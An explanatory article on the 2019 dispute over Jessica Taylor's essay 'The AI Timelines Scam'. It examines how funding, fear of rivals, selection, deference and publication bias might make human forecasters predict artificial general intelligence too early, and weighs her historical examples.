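# The 2019 debate over whether incentives inflate claims that human-level AI is near

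## What was the dispute, and what did the accusing post claim?

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the essay "The AI Timelines Scam" on 11 July 2019. She argued that financial incentives and fear lead people to predict dates for human-level artificial intelligence that are too early, and that some of them protect their predictions from correction by keeping their reasons secret. The essay started a long dispute among people who mostly read the same websites and mostly agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous. Part of the dispute was about how biased the predictions were, and in which direction. Much of the rest was about whether "scam" is a fair word for unintentional bias, and how far an outsider should believe a forecaster who will not show the evidence.

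Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as recognising faces or playing Go. The definition of AGI is loose enough that two forecasters could expect the same machines in the same years and still give dates decades apart. One may count a system as AGI once it can do most office jobs competently, while the other may wait until it beats good professionals at everything, including original science. Taylor doesn't define AGI in her essay, and people used the term inconsistently in the replies. When she cited a survey of tech executives about AGI, one critic described the figure as being about "the singularity", a much more drastic event in which machine intelligence rapidly advances beyond human understanding.

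An AI timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. Careful forecasters give probabilities for several dates, such as 10% by 2029, 35% by 2039 and 70% by 2069, because a single year doesn't show how sure they are. In the 2019 debate, "short timelines" roughly meant that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, and "long timelines" that it would probably take longer. The forecaster in this example has long timelines, but she might still spend most of her working time preparing for AGI in 2029, since that case leaves the least time to prepare.

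LessWrong user Vaniver made this point under Taylor's essay with a medical comparison. He wrote that a 5% chance of having Lyme disease is enough to make a person act, because waiting is so much worse than acting. He thought listeners often hear "we should plan for AGI in ten years" as a claim that AGI in ten years is the most likely outcome. If he was right, some of the short timelines people complained about in 2019 were plans rather than forecasts.

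### The people and the order of events

The argument took place within a small community, mostly on LessWrong, the main meeting place of the rationalists. *Publications*, part of an index to Scott Alexander's newsletter, reproduces a passage in which Alexander, one of the community's best-known writers, describes the rationalists as a group who investigate reasoning and probability. He also mentions the effective altruists, who work on how best to use charitable resources. Many people belonged to both groups.

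MIRI developed alongside LessWrong. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the site began between 2006 and 2009, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays that gave the rationalists much of their vocabulary. Yudkowsky was also a senior research fellow at MIRI. The institute was earlier called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and one of its first projects was a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI. By the mid-2010s it emphasized safety, and it gave its mission as "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact."

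Few organisations did this kind of work, and they had little money. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a survey of the field by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at about $1 million each. It also recorded a $10 million gift from Elon Musk to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which was to pass the money on to researchers. Staff and projects crossed between the institutes and the companies building AI. For example, FHI hired the machine-learning researcher Jan Leike, who then worked on a joint project between FHI and two leading AI laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind. In such a small field, one institute's opinion about timelines could reach a large share of the people working on the problem, and a complaint about "an AI organization" could easily sound like a complaint about a particular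 one.

Taylor had worked at MIRI. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, a 2015 blog post, announced that she would become a research fellow at the end of that summer, and its *July 2015 Newsletter* introduced her as a "new MIRI hire". Both also report a Future of Life Institute grant of $227,212 to Owain Evans at Oxford for work with Taylor on algorithms that learn what people want even when people behave irrationally. She later led a new research programme at MIRI.

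The date of her departure is less certain. *Jessica Taylor*, a page on the profile site me.sh, says she was at MIRI from August 2015 to June 2017. The start date fits MIRI's announcements, but the page also lists her as a current fellow, so the end date may be wrong. If it is right, she left about two years before she wrote the essay. She could draw on private conversations from her time there and after, but she was not reporting what MIRI's staff believed in the summer of 2019.

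Taylor posted the essay on her own blog and on LessWrong. The same day, a user called Milan_Griffes (2019) shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it drew two comments, compared with about a hundred on LessWrong. Alexander was among the first to object on LessWrong. He told Taylor that they seemed to have "a pretty deep disagreement" and promised to explain his side at length on Slate Star Codex, the blog he had written under a pseudonym since 2013. The journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus (2020) called it "a long-standing blog of considerable influence" and identified its author as a Bay Area psychiatrist.

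Alexander kept the promise within days with an essay, "Against Lie Inflation", that hardly discussed AI. He argued that people should keep the word "lie" for statements the speaker knows to be false. That autumn Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, replied that Alexander was choosing a definition by how angry it would make people rather than how well it fitted the facts. By the time Alexander answered him in the comments, they were debating the philosophy of language.

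LessWrong readers had mixed opinions of Taylor's essay when they later reviewed the posts of 2019. One who nominated it thought it was not very rigorous and supported its hypothesis poorly, but was glad to have engaged with the idea. Another, who had argued against parts of it when it came out, doubted that it was among the year's best posts but thought it necessary for understanding the year, because it had started months of discussion about language and the norms of debate.

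### Taylor's argument, step by step

Taylor cautioned at the start of her post that she had "highly suggestive evidence, not deductive proof". She also opened with a provocative epigraph from the essayist Nassim Taleb saying, in effect, that anyone who sees fraud and keeps quiet about it is a fraud too.

Taylor then described an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive in the next 20 years. The organisation also claimed that it had to keep many of its reasons secret, because anyone who learned them could build AGI even sooner. When Taylor repeated this to a colleague, he replied, in her paraphrase, "Wow, that's a really good lie! A lie that can't be disproven." She found the remark refreshing because she thought he had gone straight to the most likely explanation.

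The rest of the argument depends on the colleague's point. A forecaster's motives matter little when listeners can inspect the evidence for the forecast. Otherwise, listeners have to ask how likely the forecaster would be to say the same thing if it were false. Taylor used no numbers, but an invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose an outsider gives AGI within 20 years a probability of 20%, and thinks the organisation would announce that AGI is near with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, because money, fear or wishful thinking could also lead to the announcement. The announcement then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the outsider's estimate from 20% to about 27%. If the two probabilities were equal, the announcement should not change the estimate.

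This is a good argument for giving little weight to secret evidence, but it doesn't support the colleague's stronger claim. The calculation never lowers the outsider's probability below 20%, which would require the organisation to be more likely to announce a near date when AGI is far off than when it is close. The colleague's joke conflates being given almost no reason to believe a claim with being lied to.

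Taylor argued that people might well say such things regardless of the truth because optimism helps them raise money. Optimistic entrepreneurs generally raise more than others, and a leader who wants a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it. AI projects matter more if AI is possible soon, so, she wrote, there is "an economic pressure towards inflating estimates" of the chance that it is. Her example was the Human Brain Project, a European scheme to simulate the brain that won more than a billion euros. The pressure she described can inflate estimates without anyone being dishonest, either because enthusiasts don't check the convenient parts of their calculations or because the money goes to whoever is most hopeful.

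A second pressure in her account is fear of a rival. Taylor compared it to the Cold War "missile gap", in which the US Air Force overstated the Soviet arsenal, and to American alarm in the 1980s over Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. She had heard a similar argument in private conversations about AI risk: others, perhaps DeepMind or China, will develop AGI soon and will not make it safe, so we have to develop it first, and we have to discuss our strategy in private so that the others do not get the wrong ideas. Taylor judged that these fears rested on "scary stories, not historically validated threat models". In her account, a group that says others will build a weapon by default, and kill with it, is also making a moral claim to resources and to building the weapon itself. If the threat is exaggerated, so are both claims, and the community becomes worse at noticing real threats.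 Milan_Griffes excerpted these passages for the effective altruists, rather than the ones about fundraising.

Taylor then asked how the field of AI treats people who doubt it. She cited Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom AI researchers shunned after he attacked their methods in 1965. She also cited Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, the technique behind most of the AI progress of the 2010s. Several researchers had rebuked Marcus on Twitter in 2018. In Taylor's reading, they complained that he offered no solution of his own, or that he wrote for magazines instead of submitting papers to conferences, but they did not deny that deep learning was poor at reasoning.

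If critics may speak only when they offer an alternative, every critic who is heard brings a new proposal for building AGI, which is one more reason to think that AGI might come soon. Someone who has no proposal, and thinks nobody else has a good one either, is not heard. The rule therefore tilts public discussion towards short timelines, even if everyone who enforces it expects AGI to take a long time. Taylor added a note making this point because some of the researchers she quoted were themselves sceptical about near-term AGI. She added another after one of them, Zachary Lipton, told her in the comments that she had quoted him out of context.

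Taylor expected readers to ask why she was studying the credibility of the people and not the technical arguments. She answered that nobody can assess technical arguments in isolation, because social forces affect whether papers are accurate and which ones reach a given reader, especially one who is not an expert. She also argued that the date of AGI was never a purely technical question, since it depends on what people choose to do and which groups succeed. The same social forces, she said, were getting in the way of technical discussion. A well-regarded person in the AI risk field had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, arguing that getting people to think them through might speed up AGI. She also admitted that she had little to say on the technical side that Marcus had not already said.

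### What she disclaimed

Near the end, Taylor listed eight things she was not saying. In doing so, she conceded that deep learning is a major advance and that, through narrow AI, it may change the world substantially within 20 years. She also granted that AGI might arrive within 20 years, and that it matters enormously over the long run whenever it comes. She allowed that some researchers might have private information that it is near, though she thought this unlikely, and she agreed that people with technical expertise should judge the technical arguments on their merits. She accepted that many people are sincerely confused. In her view, most of what is going on is deception that people hide from their own attention, rather than conscious lying. The main form is motivated reasoning, which means reaching a convenient conclusion through biased thinking without noticing the bias.

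After its disclaimers, the post still claimed that "systematic sociopolitical phenomena" distort estimates of when AI will arrive, especially towards shorter timelines. It then said that people were "being duped into believing a lie", and a big one, given that 73% of tech executives in one survey expected AGI within ten years. This conflicted with the disclaimers, which had indicated that few people were lying, so it is unsurprising that Alexander criticized the post's wording first.

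Taylor's concessions also limit what readers can conclude from her essay, though this drew less comment. She allowed that AGI within 20 years was possible, but she gave no timeline of her own and didn't say whether she put the probability at 2% or 30%. A reader who accepts every claim in the essay can therefore tell which way to move an estimate, but not how far.

### Which rewards, exactly?

Taylor's essay named two rewards for predicting AGI soon, though summaries tend to credit it with more incentives than it contains. The rewards are funding and the moral standing that comes with a race against a dangerous rival, which justifies taking resources and building the feared technology oneself. Her section on critics adds a different mechanism, a penalty that keeps doubters quiet.

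Commenters raised the incentive to seek attention in the replies, where one pointed out that universities and think tanks are worth more when people seek their advice, so they too gain by describing a new technology as full of opportunity and danger. Another commenter brought up status by imagining how a suspicious outsider would see a researcher who keeps secrets. Taylor wrote in the thread that "cliquish inner ring dynamics", in which people adopt the beliefs and secrets of a group they want to belong to, were a more likely alternative to honesty than plain selfishness. Taylor does not discuss hiring or volunteers in the essay, and the idea that a near deadline makes it easier to persuade people to change careers comes from other writers.

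### Five claims under one title

Readers who argued about whether Taylor was right were often arguing about different things. Her essay contains at least five claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others:

1. People who make forecasts about AGI have incentives to name an early date.
2. After allowing for pressures in the other direction, the net effect is that estimates come out too early.
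3. Secrecy protects the early estimates from correction.
4. Many people hold short timelines because others have misled them.
5. The technical arguments for AGI within 20 years are weak.

Almost nobody disputed that the incentives exist. Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, for about the reasons Taylor gave, but he disputed the net effect. He wrote that Taylor could have produced an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party, since anyone who looks for pressures on one side will find them. She answered that she could not have. But in the same exchange she had also granted that there was a pull towards mainstream opinion, which in 2019 included fairly long timelines, and she does not try to weigh the two pulls against each other in her essay. The case for the net effect, on which the essay's title depends,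 is therefore much weaker than the case for the incentives.

The claim about secrecy is separate from both, because others can correct a forecast only if they can see the evidence, whether or not the forecaster is biased. It also covers far fewer people. It applies to the unnamed organisation and others like it, but not to the executives in the survey, who had given their opinion to a pollster. Nothing in the essay suggests they were hiding anything.

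Whether people have been misled depends on how they came by a belief, not on whether it is true. Someone who expects AGI by 2035 only because a confident acquaintance said so has poor grounds for the belief, even if AGI does arrive in 2035. Likewise, showing that a belief spread through hype and deference does not make it false. Alexander made this point with a rationalist proverb, "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". He added that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked at nonprofits, so he could infer little about their reasoning from the bad reasoning of executives.

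Only the last claim is about AI itself, and Taylor mostly referred readers to Marcus for it. But it matters more to her argument than its place in the essay suggests. She said in passing that if she had thought the technical arguments for near AGI had merit, she would have written a substantially different post, "or none at all". Her reading of the social forces therefore came partly from her view of the technology. Someone who found the technical arguments strong could look at the same researchers, grants and secrecy and see people reacting sensibly to something alarming.

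One commenter focused on the words "none at all" and saw two possible explanations. People might only be writing when they disagree and keeping quiet when they agree. Or people in this community who doubted near AGI might feel free to say so, while those who believed in it felt some duty to stay silent, for fear of helping the wrong people. The commenter suspected the second. In that case the published arguments would lean towards long timelines, which would also be a distortion, caused by the secrecy Taylor was complaining about.

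### Who was the target?

Vaniver mainly complained that he could not tell which scam Taylor meant. He worked at MIRI, which had announced the year before that it would keep much of its research unpublished by default. He also helped run LessWrong, but stressed that he was not writing in either role. He thought Taylor's description of people racing to build AGI before their rivals might be fair to some thinkers in the field. But he wrote that it was not a fair summary of MIRI, and he could not tell whether she meant it as one.

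Vaniver worried that the argument's vagueness would let it work as a "motte and bailey", the rationalists' name for advancing a bold claim and, when challenged, retreating to a modest one that is easy to defend. The modest claim would be that tech executives who expect AGI within ten years are probably talking up their industry, which he found quite reasonable. The bold one would be that people who worry about dangerous technology ought to discuss their strategy in the open. He found that quite unreasonable and did not see how the executives' enthusiasm could support it.

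The complaint holds up because the essay's evidence is about different groups of people. The argument from funding is about the founders of large projects. The fear of rivals comes from private conversations among people concerned with AI risk. The researchers who rebuked Marcus were academics and laboratory scientists, several of whom doubted that AGI was near. The survey was of executives, and the secrets belonged to one unnamed organisation. The word "scam" leads a reader to expect a single group with the financial motive, the secrecy, the hostility to critics and the short timelines, but Taylor did not show one. Her essay better describes several separate pressures on a loosely connected field. That is a respectable hypothesis, but it is harder to test because each pressure needs its own evidence about the people involved.

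Taylor's reply to Vaniver addressed the other half of his comment. She wrote that there could be good reasons to hide particular technical details, but that "keeping strategy secret is unwise" and that the public had grounds to distrust anyone who wanted it badly informed. She did not say in that reply whether she had meant MIRI.

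## How could money, attention and recruits bias a forecast without anyone lying?

Taylor conceded that few of the people she criticised were knowingly lying, so her argument depends on rewards affecting forecasts in some other way. At least five ways are plausible, and three of them could operate even if every forecaster reasoned well.

### Optimists start the organisations

A person who expects AGI in 15 years has a strong reason to found an institute or take a job at one. Someone who expects it in 90 years will probably do something else, and journalists are unlikely to ask for their forecast. The people who speak for the field are therefore an unrepresentative sample, even if none of them has changed an estimate to please anyone.

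An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each person in a large, well-informed population makes an honest best guess of the number of years until AGI. The guesses follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve) with a median of 40 years and a log standard deviation of 0.8, so about two thirds of them fall between 18 and 89 years. If only the tenth of people with the earliest guesses go to work on AGI, everyone in the field guesses less than about 14 years (40 × e^(−1.28 × 0.8)). Their median guess is the 5th percentile of the whole population, or about 11 years (40 × e^(−1.645 × 0.8)). A visitor to the field would find near-unanimous agreement that AGI is roughly a decade away, even though everyone gave an honest guess.

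Even a much weaker filter has a large effect. If a person's chance of joining is inversely proportional to their guess, so that someone who says 20 years is twice as likely to join as someone who says 40, the median guess inside the field falls from 40 years to about 21. Funding can then filter the group again, as Taylor noted.

The research group AI Impacts looked for this effect in public predictions that MIRI had collected. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. The samples were small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000. AI Impacts also acknowledged that expertise could explain the gap, since AGI researchers may know something the others don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting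 and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, repeats the warning about optimistic experts but cites AI Impacts for it, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of 59 people who attended an invitation-only meeting on existential risk in 2026. Half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036 as the date by which AGI was 50% likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. One reader of the leaders' survey estimated from a graph that the middle half of the researchers' answers for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. He thought the difference came mostly from who had answered. Another reader thought the wording mattered more, because the leaders were judging when machines could do over 90% of jobs and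 the researchers were judging when they could do all of them. A commenter called titotal pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

The best test of selection would be to record people's estimates before they choose a career. If selection explains the gap, people who later join the field will already have predicted earlier dates than those who don't, and joining will not change their estimates.

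### People believe what makes their work matter

Motivated reasoning would shift researchers' forecasts after they joined the field. A researcher might arrive expecting AGI in 40 years and drift towards 20 as their salary, friendships and sense of purpose come to depend on the problem being urgent. Detecting this would require following the same people over time and comparing them with equally informed people who had no stake in the answer. The case for motivated reasoning would be especially strong if a researcher's estimate moved back after they changed jobs, with no new evidence about AI.

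Another invented case puts numbers on Taylor's point about enthusiasts who don't check convenient calculations. Suppose that a forecaster's honest mistakes make AGI look ten years too near or ten years too far, equally often. He rereads his work only when AGI looks too far off to justify his project, and he then finds and corrects half of the mistakes. All the errors towards early dates survive, but only half of those towards late dates do, so his forecasts come out two and a half years too early on average. He sincerely believes every one of them. (Whether that deserves a word like "scam" is a separate question.)

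In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, considered someone asked to spend twenty years preparing for early AI on a probability of perhaps 1%. If early AI did not arrive, the work would usually look like a waste afterwards. He expected this to put people off such work. But it is easy to see how those who took it on anyway might find 1% uncomfortable and be strongly tempted to settle on a higher number. That is a guess about psychology, and there is much less data on it than on selection. AI Impacts listed wishful thinking and self-serving bias only among the explanations it had not ruled out.

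### Members defer to insiders

Most people who have an opinion about AGI haven't worked it out for themselves. Deferring to someone better informed is usually sensible, but it becomes a problem when listeners count repeated opinions as separate judgements. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that the community's knowledge of timelines came from something like ten people, while everyone treated everyone else's opinion as independent. This is a social proof cascade, in which a belief spreads because people defer to each other.

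When forecasters copy one another, the main effect is to make people too confident in the average forecast. Suppose fifty forecasters make independent errors with a standard deviation of ten years. The error in their average then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 years. If the fifty are really copying five people, with ten copies of each forecast, it is about 4.5 years, but a listener who assumes all fifty are independent will still expect 1.4. Copying makes a community's dates too early only if the people being copied name dates that are too early.

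People can also mistake deference for reasoning. One commenter under Clarke's post observed that listeners who are told AI is so many years away "because XYZ technical reasons" may think they are weighing the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. Another described tracing a rumour in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain threshold. More than a dozen people had told him this, and the ones he questioned had heard it from clever friends, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Almost nobody could explain the reasoning, but he said the prediction came true about a year later.

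In 2021 Eli Tyre, a LessWrong user, described Berkeley, where MIRI is based, as a place where short timelines had spread through social proof. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI early, replied that deferential people mostly held medium or long timelines. If he was right, deference was pushing the community's forecasts later. In another LessWrong exchange he offered some evidence from a poll of readers of one of his posts, which asked for their estimates before and after taking other people's opinions into account. The estimates based only on their own reasoning were notably earlier. He called this weak evidence, and the respondents were people who had chosen to read him.

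The two accounts can both be true, because the effect of deference depends on whom people defer to. Someone living among the staff of a few Berkeley institutes might have picked up early dates from them. Someone elsewhere who relied on the most thorough public report of the time, by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, would have picked up a median of around 2050. For *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), Clarke and McCaffary asked forum users in October 2022 whom they relied on most for timelines, and 91 answered. The most common answers were themselves and Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others came next. The sample was self-selected, and claiming to have one's own view is flattering, so deference was probably more common than the answers suggest. The survey also came a year after Tyre's remarks and did not single out Berkeley,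 so it can't settle the disagreement.

Later evidence is also mixed. In the comments on Toby Ord's essay *Broad timelines*, one forecaster gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated within five years. They say that deferring to others makes their median somewhat later, but that in public they usually state something closer to their own view, to avoid starting "deference cascades". This fits Kokotajlo's account. But a commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* noted that explicit forecasting models sometimes imply later dates than the "vibes" at AI companies and Bay Area house parties. That is closer to what Tyre described.

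Two studies from 2025 asked people to guess what others believed, though about conscious machines and not AGI. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the median AI researcher gave a 25% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, but researchers guessed on average that their colleagues' median was about 44%. Anyone who deferred to that imagined consensus would shift towards an earlier date even though no forecaster had misled them. This error didn't appear when the same study asked for the year at which the chance reached 50%. The typical researcher guessed the group's answer to that question correctly. *Futures with Digital Minds* found that experts in philosophy, science and social science predicted 33.2% where the actual median was 35%, so people don't always misjudge their peers.

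If many people change their dates within weeks of one prominent person doing so, and can't name a new argument that persuaded them, they were probably deferring, as people do in a cascade. As a simpler check, Clarke proposed asking anyone who gives a date how they arrived at it.

### Planning for an early date sounds like expecting one

The fourth mechanism is the misunderstanding behind Vaniver's Lyme disease comparison. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics for a 5% chance of Lyme disease, a stranger who sees only the prescription might well assume, wrongly, that the doctor has diagnosed it.

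Cotton-Barratt worked out when the same logic applies to AI safety research. He compared a little extra work on "AI soon", meaning within 20 years, with a little extra work on "AI later", meaning 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that each doubling of the total effort on a problem adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth less the more work the problem will eventually receive. If AI comes late, many more people will have had time to help. The value of early-scenario work relative to late-scenario work is the product of three ratios:

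(probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total work later will receive ÷ total work soon will receive)

He used the median estimates from researchers at the institute. They judged early AI 0.22 times as likely as later AI, but thought today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these figures gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra effort on early AI, though it was less likely, was worth about three times as much as extra effort on later AI.

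The result depends heavily on those inputs. Estimates for the last ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and using the lowest lowers the result to about 0.5, which favours the later scenario. He also built a second model, in which work done today attracts more work tomorrow, and there the later scenario was about 50% more valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models and weakly favoured more attention to early AI. He also warned that such work might be misunderstood if it grew too large, because it might communicate "a confidence that AI is coming soon" and look silly when AI failed to arrive.

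Anyone can test for this by asking forecasters what year they are planning for and what probability they give it. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of runaway AI progress, is set in 2027, but at publication Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. When readers of Ord's essay asked about the difference, one of the authors explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that moving a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. The author also gave some weight to warning people that things could get strange very soon. None of this is deceptive, but a reader who saw only the title would have got an earlier date than either man's median.

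Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, remarked that people used "timelines are short" as an excuse not to learn long-range planning. Cotton-Barratt's argument doesn't support them, because Cotton-Barratt recommends a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late scenarios. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, argues that the people trying to reduce existential risk have neglected the late scenarios and put too much into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. If so, some of them may have gone from thinking the early scenario deserves extra work to believing it is the actual one, without noticing the change.

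### Alarming claims travel further

The sample of forecasts that reaches the public might be biased even if the experts' beliefs were not. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, first published in 2015, gives several reasons. People who expect AGI in a decade worry about it more than people who expect it in a century, so they write about it more. Publishers also prefer more worrying books. Finally, people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share, though this favours very late dates as well as very early ones.

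The way people record predictions can also add bias. AI Impacts imagined ten authors writing books about 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others have no reason to. Someone collecting the predictions would find a median of about 2025, even though the median for all ten authors is 2050. Something similar happened with a real bet over whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. An early version of MIRI's collection of predictions included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who bet that one would, but left out Mitchell Kapor, who bet against him.

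The remedy is to compare the forecasts people volunteer with those they give when asked, because a survey also reaches people who would never write a book about AGI. AI Impacts made this comparison and found, in what it called a very rough estimate, that public statements predicted AGI less than a decade earlier than survey answers did at the median.

Surveys don't remove the problem entirely, since newspapers choose which answers to print. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed the survey of 2,778 researchers. The survey covered the pace and effects of AI progress in general, but the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Newspapers probably favor early dates for AGI in the same way, though the 5% figure is not itself a timeline.

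### Why the size of the bias stays unknown

If the five mechanisms are at work, we should expect people inside the field to give earlier dates for AGI than people outside it, agree with each other more than their evidence warrants, and sound more urgent than their own probability estimates justify. We should also expect the public to hear mostly from those who give the earliest dates. But an outsider would see much the same pattern if AGI really were close and the people nearest to the work had noticed first.

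The two gaps AI Impacts measured can't be added together to estimate the total bias. It found that AGI researchers expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did, and that public statements gave dates up to a decade sooner than surveys did. But AGI researchers make many of the public statements, so adding the gaps would count some of the same optimism twice. AGI researchers may also expect it sooner partly because they know more, in which case correcting for the full two decades would make the forecast less accurate.

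The visitor to the invented field of optimists, who hears a median of 11 years, has the same problem. Selection alone could produce that number. It could also come from an ordinary cross-section of people whose honest median was 40 years, if each had talked themselves into cutting their estimate by nearly three quarters, or from a group with good evidence that AGI was 11 years away. To distinguish these explanations, the visitor would need to know what the same people would have said if they had nothing to gain from the answer. Even a precise measurement of one mechanism would not give the total bias, because the other mechanisms may add to it and any pressures towards late dates would offset it.

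## Do the examples offered as evidence hold up?

Taylor offered five examples as evidence of the bias but did not try to measure it. They were a European project to simulate the brain, a Japanese computer project, a Cold War scare about missiles, the treatment of two critics of AI, and a survey of executives. Some are much better evidence than others, and the best one is not about AI.

Wrong forecasts by people who needed money are easy to find, because nearly everyone who runs a large research project needs money and many large projects disappoint. To support the claim that people inflate forecasts to win resources, an example also needs some sign that the prospect of money affected the forecast. Such signs are much harder to find, and Taylor did not look for them in most of her examples.

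### The Human Brain Project

On 22 July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he was going to simulate the human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to the 2019 Atlantic article *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise*. Markram had not simulated the brain when Taylor published her essay, eleven days before the ten years ran out.

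Taylor was right about what the project promised, but she overstated its EU funding, which she put at 1.3 billion euros. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the project was promised €1 billion and received €607 million. Of that, €406 million came from the EU, less than a third of Taylor's figure. She couldn't have known the final total in 2019, since the project ran until 2023, but even the promised sum was smaller than hers. She may have mixed up currencies. An extract from the Atlantic article in the Genetic Literacy Project's *the Human Brain Project promised to simulate a human brain* (2019) converts the €1 billion to about $1.42 billion, and other conversions from the time of the award come to about $1.3 billion.

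Taylor also wrote that the project was widely considered a failure by 2013, the year it started. Hundreds of neuroscientists did sign an open letter criticising its direction and management, but not until July 2014. Neither mistake weakens her argument much, because €406 million is still a lot of money for a project whose founder had made a promise he could not keep.

It is less clear whether Markram's promise won the project its funding. He made it four years before the project began, and his consortium described its aim differently when it bid for the money. *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, a retrospective brochure from the Human Brain Project, reprints the consortium's summary from 2012. In it, the consortium proposed to lay "the technical foundations" for computer-based brain research, bring together data from different disciplines, and help researchers find new treatments and new kinds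 of computer, but did not mention a simulated brain or a deadline.

On the other hand, Markram was still telling people that the project would be able to simulate the brain at the level of its cells within a decade. Scientific American describes widespread scepticism among neuroscientists. If the European Commission funded the project to get the simulation, it went against the judgement of many specialists, as Taylor would predict. But it may have had other aims, since the funding scheme was meant to boost European industry and its other winner was a project on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick.

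Reading the losing bids would help show whether optimism helped Markram win. It probably did if the other bidders were noticeably more cautious, but it doesn't explain why he won if they promised just as much. Even if optimism did help, Markram may have believed his own claims, in which case the competition rewarded sincere optimism and didn't lead anyone to exaggerate.

Calling the whole project a failure is also too harsh. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) credits it with digital brain atlases, simulation platforms and advances in neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on nerve cells. EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that grew out of the project, describes the assessors' conclusion as strongly positive in its *Independent expert report*. EBRAINS has an obvious interest in saying so, and the Commission was reporting on its own investment,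 but outside experts did the assessment and the atlases do exist. These results make the example slightly better for Taylor, because a funder who gets something useful for its money has less reason to hold the founder to the original date, so the next founder has less reason to be careful.

Markram's case is about how people sell ambitious science in general, since a simulated brain is not the same thing as AGI. A faithful simulation might not have been able to do anyone's job, and an AI company might reach AGI without simulating neurons.

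### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project comes closer to AI. The Japanese government launched it in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason by running logic programs on many processors at once. Taylor put the cost at $400 million, or about $730 million in 2019 dollars.

In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close". Its researchers had built prototypes with up to 1,000 processors that could do some kinds of reasoning very fast, and experts told the newspaper that some of this was technically impressive. But the researchers had not made machines truly intelligent or produced technology that Japanese computer companies wanted. The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, complained that outsiders had exaggerated his aims at the start and then blamed him for missing them.

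Taylor was more interested in the American response. A group of American companies had formed a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Partly to meet the Japanese challenge, the Defense Department had started the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme on intelligent machines, including self-driving tanks. The initiative spent roughly $1 billion in ten years, more than twice what Taylor says Japan spent on its project.

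She bolded a passage of the newspaper's report in which some American computer scientists privately admitted that colleagues did "perhaps" overstate the scope and threat of the Japanese project to coax more research money out of the government. This is the essay's only direct testimony that people exaggerated for money, so it deserves more attention than the project's failure.

The scientists' testimony is also weak. They were anonymous, they were talking about other people, and they qualified what they said. They were also speaking ten years later, when the Japanese effort had visibly fallen short and it was flattering to have known better. The public record does show that some of the people raising the alarm had something to gain. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, published a book with the writer Pamela McCorduck in 1983 that warned of the Japanese challenge and called for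 an American response. He had also co-founded companies that sold expert systems, the leading commercial form of AI at the time. He may well have been sincerely worried, because someone who has spent a career on expert systems will naturally expect a country that invests in machine reasoning to soon grow rich.

If the anonymous scientists were right, their colleagues exaggerated Japan's strength. They only needed to tell Congress that Japan might take over the computer industry, not that machines would soon match human beings. The episode is therefore good support for Taylor's claim about fear of a rival, but only indirect support for her claim about dates.

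People can exaggerate a rival's progress toward a technology and still be right that the technology is near. In the early 1940s, many of the physicists who worked on the American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. They greatly overestimated the German effort, but they were right that a bomb was possible within a few years. Similarly, if someone in 2019 was exaggerating the danger from DeepMind or China, it did not follow that AGI was far away.

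### The missile gap

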